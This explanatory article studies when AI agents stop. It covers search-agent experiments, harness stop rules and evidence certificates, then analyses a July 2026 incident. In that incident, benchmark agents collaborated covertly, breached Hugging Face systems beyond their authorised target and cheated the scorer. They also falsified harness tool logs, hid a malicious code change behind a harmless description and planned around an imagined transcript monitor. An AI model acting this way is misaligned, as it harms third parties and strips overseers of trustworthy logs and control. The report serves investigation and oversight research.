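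After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model on the copy to say in one word whether the last result had been USEFUL or USELESS. They then discarded the copy, so the agent never saw the question or its reply. For most models, they did this after the run by replaying the record. When the source was failing, every model whose judgments they recorded called its results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. When they first retrieved a paragraph needed to answer the task question, five of the models called it useful in 57 to 98 per cent of cases, so they were not calling every result useless.

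Five of the seven agents answered on at most 7 per cent of questions after judging five results in a row useless. Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 such questions and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Otherwise they kept searching until they ran out of actions. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 called every result irrelevant and recalled at the sixth step that Barlow, the man the question asked about, was in a band, but it kept searching and never answered. When the harness forced Haiku to answer after five such judgments, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Unforced, it answered only one of them.

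An agent may have good reason to continue after a useless result, because a new query might work. The researchers therefore used another copy to ask three of the smaller models how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, which could explain its persistence. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. These estimates are self-reports, and the models may not compute anything like them while they search.

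The four open models that had not been trained specifically for search also usually wrote, in their next piece of reasoning, whether the last result had helped. These statements agreed with the judgments on the copy in 87 to 96 per cent of cases. After writing five times in a row that a result was useless, Llama-3.1-8B answered on only 1 of 266 questions. Models in the calculator experiments showed a similar gap between registering a need and acting on it, but the better signal there was hidden in the network. In the search experiments the judgment is in plain text, but an auditor who relied on it to predict the next action would still be wrong.

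### Different evidence at the same step

When an agent answers after five useless results, it may have stopped because of the results, because it always answers at about that step, or because its budget was running out. Comparing how often agents answer after four or five failures with how often they answer after one or two can't separate these explanations, because more failures also take more steps. A simulated agent that always answers with its sixth action, whatever the results, scores +0.50 on this comparison and so appears to respond to failures.

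The researchers therefore compare decisions at the same step. After *t* results, group A contains the decisions where the agent has judged all *t* results useless. In group B, it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The time-matched contrast Δ is the difference between the shares of the two groups that answer, averaged over the decisions after three to six results:

Δ = Σ_t w_t (p_t^A − p_t^B) / Σ_t w_t

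Here p_t^A and p_t^B are the two shares at step *t*, and the weight w_t is larger for steps with more decisions in both groups. The calculation leaves out the last permitted action, when any agent has a reason to answer.

Suppose each group has 100 decisions after the third, fourth and fifth results. The table shows how many of these decisions each of four hypothetical agents would turn into answers, with group A listed first.

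| Agent | After 3 results | After 4 | After 5 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers after five useless results in a row | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 100, 0 | +0.33 |
| Always answers after the fifth result | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0 |
| Answers only with its last action | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Answers more often if it has found something useful | 2, 12 | 2, 12 | 2, 12 | −0.10 |

The first two agents behave identically when the source fails from the start. They differ only in group B, where one useful result has restarted the count. The first agent's Δ is (0 + 0 + 1) / 3, well below 1, because its rule makes a difference at only one of the three steps.

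The last agent is behaving sensibly, so a negative Δ does not prove that an agent ignores useless results. To separate the effect of the current run of useless judgments from that of an earlier useful result, the researchers fitted a statistical model of the chance of answering that included both. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each additional useless judgment lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points. With a rule that forced an answer after five useless judgments, the same calculation gave an increase of 15 to 17 points.

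### Permission, deadlines and rules in the prompt

The original prompt left out the eight-action limit and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Perhaps the agents continued because nobody had told them to do otherwise. The researchers tested several additions to the prompt, and the table gives Δ for each. The last column is for the version in which the harness forces the answer.

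| Model | Original prompt | Permission | Budget | Rule in words | Visible count | Forced by harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.19 | −0.10 | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.15 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.08 | not tested | +0.33 |

Permission to answer from memory hardly changed how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B performed. Qwen3-8B answered earlier, but this was premature when the search recovered after three failures, because the model answered 55 per cent of questions before seeing any real results.

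Telling the smaller models their budget and showing them a counter of remaining actions made them answer at the deadline. Doubling the budget to 16 actions moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth and did not improve success. Qwen3-32B answered earlier, at around the sixth action. Its Δ was 0.00, so at any given step it answered equally often whether or not it had judged an earlier result useful, although its score of +0.32 on the simpler comparison of early and late failures looks like a response to the evidence.

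One version of the prompt stated the rule that the agent should answer after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it to some extent. Another version added each judgment and the running count to the conversation at every step, and asked the model to weigh continuing against answering. Qwen2.5-7B's success rose from 19.2 to 36.0 per cent, but Δ was negative for all three models that received the count. Qwen2.5-7B had started answering early regardless of what it found, which happened to improve its success on these questions.

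Claude Haiku 4.5 did better when the prompt offered one point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 points per search. With this penalty, Haiku answered almost every question on the failing source, and its average success over all six versions was about five percentage points higher than with the forced answer. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because these runs also included a fix for badly formatted replies. However, Haiku's decisions to stop did not follow the evidence, so an operator could not infer from an early answer that the source had failed. An operator who cares only about correct answers might still prefer the penalty.

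### Claude Sonnet 5 and training

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence when given the original prompt. The researchers had not saved most of its judgments, so they compared a source that failed from the start with one that failed from the third result on. At the same step, Sonnet answered 12 percentage points more often when the source had failed from the start (confidence interval 5 to 18). It still used all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where, in a separate run, it had judged five results in a row useless. The test covered only 100 questions.

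Longer reasoning did not have the same effect. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97 per cent of questions on the failing source, compared with 11 per cent with it off. But when the source recovered after two failures, the model answered 47 per cent of questions before any real result arrived. Training a model to search did not reliably help either. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search tool, was no more likely to stop at a given step when the source had been failing for longer.

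In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) directly train a model to decide when to stop. In their medical task, one model questions a simulated patient and must decide when it has heard enough for a diagnosis. They look for an exchange that raises the rate of correct diagnoses by at least 50 percentage points, and label the dialogue up to that point "terminate". They then replace only this last exchange with one that leaves the success rate below 30 per cent, and label the result "continue". Because the two dialogues have the same length, the model cannot learn to stop merely because a dialogue is long. The time-matched contrast uses the same idea to test agents.

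Liu and colleagues report better diagnoses and fewer wasted questions than with other fine-tuning methods. Each training example includes an explanation of why stopping or continuing is right, which GPT-4o writes after receiving the correct label. The trained model generates its explanation before it decides, but these examples train it to give plausible reasons for the right label, whether or not those reasons determined the label.

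### Counting in the harness

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, the rule that worked for every open model lets the harness decide when to stop searching. After each result, the harness asks the one-word question in a copy of the conversation. If the model replies USELESS five times in a row, the harness disables the search tools, and the model can only submit an answer.

The positive Δ in the last column of the earlier table follows from this design, so it is not a finding about the models. The design did not determine whether success would rise or fall. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the source that never works and then averaged over all six versions.

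| Model | Never works, original prompt | Never works, forced answer | Average, original prompt | Average, budget stated | Average, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.3 | 10.0 | 19.2 | 32.8 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 15.3 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7 | 26.7 | 50.9 | 58.1 | 57.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 50.1 | not tested | 59.8 |
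| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.0 | 51.0 | 63.2 | not tested | 65.3 |

The average improved for all six models, although Sonnet's gain could be due to chance. Stating the budget alone did about as well for three models and much better for Qwen2.5-7B. The forced answer has the advantage of keeping the stopping point the same when the budget changes. With 16 actions instead of eight, Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models still typically answered at the sixth action.

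The rule also makes it easy to explain why a search ended. If the harness disabled the search tools, the count had reached five, and an auditor can check each of the five replies in the log. The stopping condition is now in code, like the loop condition in the expenses script, but the judgment that a result is useless still comes from the network. The counter rises by one whether the model compared the paragraph with the question or only noticed that a name was missing.

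Software can also judge whether a result is useless. In another test, the harness treated a result as useless if fewer than a quarter of the question's content words appeared in the result's first 400 characters. This rule did about as well as the models' own judgments, but the failing source returned unrelated paragraphs, which are easy to spot. In a harder version, the failing source returned paragraphs on the right topic that did not contain the answer. Llama-3.1-8B then succeeded 14 per cent of the time with its own judgments and 6 per cent with the rule, and the other two models each did five percentage points better with their own judgments. Making the judgment inspectable therefore lowered success when the failure was less obvious.

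The researchers also replaced the extra question with a keyword search of the model's written reasoning. If the first two sentences of a thought dismiss the last result, the counter goes up. For the three models that regularly write such sentences, the success rate stayed within one percentage point of the rate under the original rule. Here the written judgment is a cause of the stop, because the harness acts on the text.

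A threshold of five suits sources that recover after at most three failures, as they did in the main experiment. When the source recovered after five failures, the rule ended the search just before the first real result, and Qwen3-8B's success fell from 41.0 to 19.7 per cent. A forced answer also comes from the model's memory, with nothing in the record to support it. Haiku answered 114 questions correctly but failed to answer 170 others correctly. The benchmark scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, although the difference would matter to a shop that pays out refunds.

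### A certificate before the run may end

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes "evidence-carrying termination", a check that forbids unsupported answers. To end a run as complete, the agent must submit a certificate that lists, for each claim in its answer, the part of the task the claim answers, its value, the tool results that support it, and the operation that produces the value from those results. Ordinary software compares the certificate with a task contract that the agent cannot edit and with a ledger of everything the tools returned.

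In the expenses example, an agent might claim that employee E07 spent 3,120 euros. The certificate would cite her expense lines and name addition as the operation. The checker confirms that the tool call succeeded, that the cited lines exist, and that they belong to E07 and the right quarter, then adds them up itself. If the sum is 3,120 and the contract permits addition, the claim passes. If any claim fails, the agent receives the reason and the run continues. The contract can also specify how many results a claim needs, so that an employee without records isn't counted as within the limit without anyone noticing.

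Liu first tested the checker on 36 invented tasks, each with one correct ending and eight faulty ones. The faults included missing parts of the answer, altered values and citations of nonexistent results. The checker accepted all 36 correct endings and none of the 288 faulty ones. A stopping check taken from an existing agent accepted 252 of the faulty endings, but it decided every case using built-in shortcuts, without calling a language model. A language model given the full record accepted only 56 faulty endings, but also blocked 18 of the 36 correct ones. Liu acknowledges that the faults match the rules the checker enforces, so its perfect score mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

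In a second test, agents continued from a point where some evidence was still missing. With the existing agent's full control software, 40 of 66 runs ended with an unsupported answer, compared with none under the checker. Including the 66 runs that began with all the evidence, 97 of 132 ended with a supported answer under the checker and 92 with the other software. If the runs with all the evidence succeeded under both, as these figures suggest, the checker raised the number of supported answers among the other 66 from 26 to 31, and the remaining 35 ended without a completed answer. The checker thus mainly turned unsupported answers into unfinished runs. It also added about one round with the model per run.

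The two harness rules suit different situations. A quiz agent loses nothing by guessing once its source has failed, while a refund agent without evidence should hand the case to a person. An auditor can check more of the ending with a certificate than with a count of useless results, because the auditor can recompute every value in the answer. The certificate shows why the harness allowed the run to end, but not why the network submitted it at that point or cited those particular lines. Its guarantee depends on the contract and on the software that fills the ledger. If the contract contains an outdated travel limit, for example, a wrong report will pass.

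## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: inferring agents' reasons from their records

A certificate or a count of useless results can explain why a run ended, because a developer built it into the harness beforehand. After an unexpected incident, investigators have only what the software happened to store.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program using one specified vulnerability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to some of its internal systems. Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to work persistently and with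 other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two reports from August 2026 differ on why the agents did this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.) OpenAI's technical report instead describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

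### A check that OpenAI did not run

An agent passes an ExploitGym task by submitting a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of the break-in. The benchmark's developers estimate that for 30 to 40 per cent of targets, the specified vulnerability does not make a break-in possible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198.

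According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a universal cheat within four hours, which let them get the flags without solving the tasks. But they did not simply submit the flags. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and in their written reasoning they predicted a second check, in which a language model would read each agent's transcript and fail any agent that had not used the specified vulnerability. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never ran this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

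An investigator who knew only the real scoring rule and the agents' actions would struggle to explain why agents that already had their flags kept working for days. The reasoning text and messages provide an explanation, which also fits the warnings some agents gave newcomers not to look at their own flags, in case the imagined check found the flag too early in the transcript.

### The records and their gaps

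Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days in total. Their two main sources were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which contain each agent's actions and unedited written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to cover roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI picked 1,196 transcripts by a simple search for use of the message board. To test how complete this collection was, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and looked for the actions that had produced them. They found the actions for 93 messages and traced six more to an agent in the collection without finding the exact action.

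Many transcripts are still missing short stretches, and some end too early. The transcripts also don't record when each action happened, which matters for working out what an agent had read before it joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from clock readings in tool results. When they tested the method on known times, 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time, but the worst was about nine hours off.

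In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had interfered with the harness, the software that runs their tool calls, so the transcripts show results that the displayed commands did not produce. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators cannot rule out others that were better hidden. Auditors of these transcripts therefore cannot safely assume, as they normally would, that the harness logged actions correctly whatever the model wrote.

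Most of the transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, often many millions of tokens each. Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol read them and pick out passages. They warn that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and Sol's account did not make the deception clear. They also cannot rule out that Sol misled them deliberately, since the same model had taken part in the attack. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can check by hand.

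Outside readers can check even less, because OpenAI limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the reasoning, which left many passages only in paraphrase.

### The motives of 100 agents

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had Sol analyse the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Sol tagged every motive it found in an agent's reasoning, so an agent could have several.

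| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or transcripts of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

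The first two tags hardly separate the two explanations, because at least 86 agents must have had both:

97 + 89 − 100 = 86

The second tag is also ambiguous, since a transcript of an earlier run may show how to solve a task or how the scorer judged the attempt. Sol therefore also chose a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for around 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30 per cent. If 15 of the agents in the scorer group belonged in the other group, the two would be the same size. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels closely, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

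The choice of agents may also have affected the result, because these 100 joined when the board was filling up with messages about the attack. Their reasoning may repeat what they had just read, and the agents that started the attack may have had other reasons. The steering experiments on tool calls also showed that a model can write a fluent reason that did not cause its choice.

### Evidence from what the agents did

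The order of events suggests that the scorer was the main motive. When the attack began, the agents had been able to produce flags for about two days. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. From the evening of 9 July until the attack, most activity on the board was about making a flag look legitimate, and the attack grew out of this work.

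Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information about the scorer. One had a large budget left but agreed to end its run early for such an experiment, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." It had already seen its flag and expected to fail the imagined check, so by its own account it had little to lose, and its choice may not have been altruistic. The agent that first proposed these experiments removed its own experiment minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

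There is also good evidence that agents were looking for answers. The search for access to Hugging Face began after one agent found a restricted collection of runs from a similar benchmark, and agents downloaded private benchmark files during the attack. OpenAI's review of the training runs behind the research model found that cheating became more common as training went on and usually meant finding answers on public websites or in version history. In one training task, an agent copied the reference solution into its submission and was rewarded for it. A model with this history might look for answers out of habit, even when it already has a flag. But the restricted runs and private files could have contained clues about scoring as well as answers, so the downloads fit both motives.

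Many agents may have had no definite plan. Wijk and colleagues write that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. One leading coordinator wrote that it might find other agents' hidden logs and could "help broader ecosystem". The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them showed that an initial form of access worked.

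Another coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were running the target programs, which the agents wanted to replace with easier ones. When other agents found no such connection, it seemed to lose interest, as one would expect if that was its reason. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. A large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs. Nobody can tell, therefore, whether they would have used what they found to fool the scorer or to copy answers.

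Wijk and colleagues searched a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning text that they were doing something unintended. This makes one early explanation unlikely, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, that the models may not have considered their actions cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued anyway, because "task impossible, peers doing it". One agent called the activity malicious and declined to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

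### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI does not say how many agents were looking for solutions, and it publishes no labels like those of Wijk and colleagues. It classes the attack as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way that the designers did not intend. Its shorter summary of the incident calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions could apply to an agent looking for answers or to one trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI also reports that models tried to trick the evaluator. The two reports therefore agree that the agents were trying to cheat the benchmark, but differ over what the agents were mainly looking for at Hugging Face.

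The two reports also appear to differ over the logs. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found false tool results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI's statement comes in a passage about training, so it may refer to other runs. It may also mean that the logs correctly stored the text the model received, even where that text didn't match what had happened on the machine. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither report discusses the discrepancy.

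### What each motive predicts

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate which motives lie behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. In this case, Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' motives, but the effects of training were outside their remit. OpenAI studied training but did not break down the motives of individual agents.

Some corrections work whatever the agents' motive was. OpenAI has restricted network access for its research systems and expanded its monitoring of written reasoning. It says the current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But to predict what a model will do under new conditions, or to train it to behave differently, OpenAI needs to know what the behaviour depends on. The table lists changes to the next evaluation that could distinguish between the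 motives.

| Main motive | Change to the evaluation | Expected behaviour | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how the scorer works | State the full scoring rule | Agents stop investigating the scorer | Protect the flags and check how agents obtain them |
| Find solutions | Use new tasks with no stored solutions, and say so | Agents stop searching for answers | Stop rewarding copied answers in training |
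| Get past an impossible task | Remove the unsolvable tasks | Agents work on the task as intended | Test every task before use |
| Help other agents | Give solvable tasks, but leave requests for help on a board | Agents still respond to the requests | Train agents to distrust unverified messages |
| Collect access wherever they can | Make all of these changes | Agents still probe other systems | Train agents to stay within the permitted systems |

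The wrong correction could make matters worse. If OpenAI told the agents that only the flag counts, agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer would no longer have a reason to, but they could pass by submitting the flags they had worked out. The evaluation would then appear to be running normally even though its scores were worthless. Agents that were looking for solutions out of habit might carry on as before.

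OpenAI has tried one change of this general kind. It built a test of how often models compromise systems outside the task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth when OpenAI used the harness and system prompt of a commercial product. The prompt for its coding agent Codex, for example, encourages the model to stay within bounds. This shows that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, but the harness and prompt changed together, and neither change isolates a motive.

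OpenAI also found that agents set to higher reasoning effort were more likely to use the message board. These agents may have been more determined, or may have had more time to come across it.

### What hidden states could add

Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators therefore could not give agents different information about the scorer and rerun them from just before they joined the attack.

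A model's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text it has processed. OpenAI has kept this model's weights in restricted storage, so it could also recompute the hidden states for any complete stretch of a July transcript, apart from small numerical differences. This would be much safer than letting the model act again, because the model would not need tools or have to write anything. Recomputing the states would not work where a transcript has gaps, because the missing text would have affected every later state.

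To interpret these states, researchers would need a probe trained on runs in which they knew what the agent was looking for. They could create such runs in a sealed simulation. In half of them, researchers would give the agent the scoring rule but no solution, and in the other half a solution but not the scoring rule. The probe would read the hidden state just before the agent first tried to reach a restricted site. Another model's hidden states would be of little use, so OpenAI would have to run the research model again to produce these examples, with the necessary precautions.

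As with tool choice, researchers would have to compare the probe with a text-only classifier, because the probe might detect only the topic. The agents in July had been reading and writing about the scorer for days, whatever their reason for joining the attack. The probe would be most useful for the 86 or more agents whose reasoning mentions both motives, but the topic would also most easily skew its results for those agents.

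Researchers could use steering in the simulation to test whether a motive affects the choice. They would remove the direction associated with the scorer from the hidden states and count how many agents still tried to reach the restricted site. They would then do the same with the direction associated with solutions, and with random directions as a control. If only removing the scorer direction changed the count, that would support Wijk and colleagues' conclusion. They would also need to remove both directions at once, in case either motive was enough by itself.
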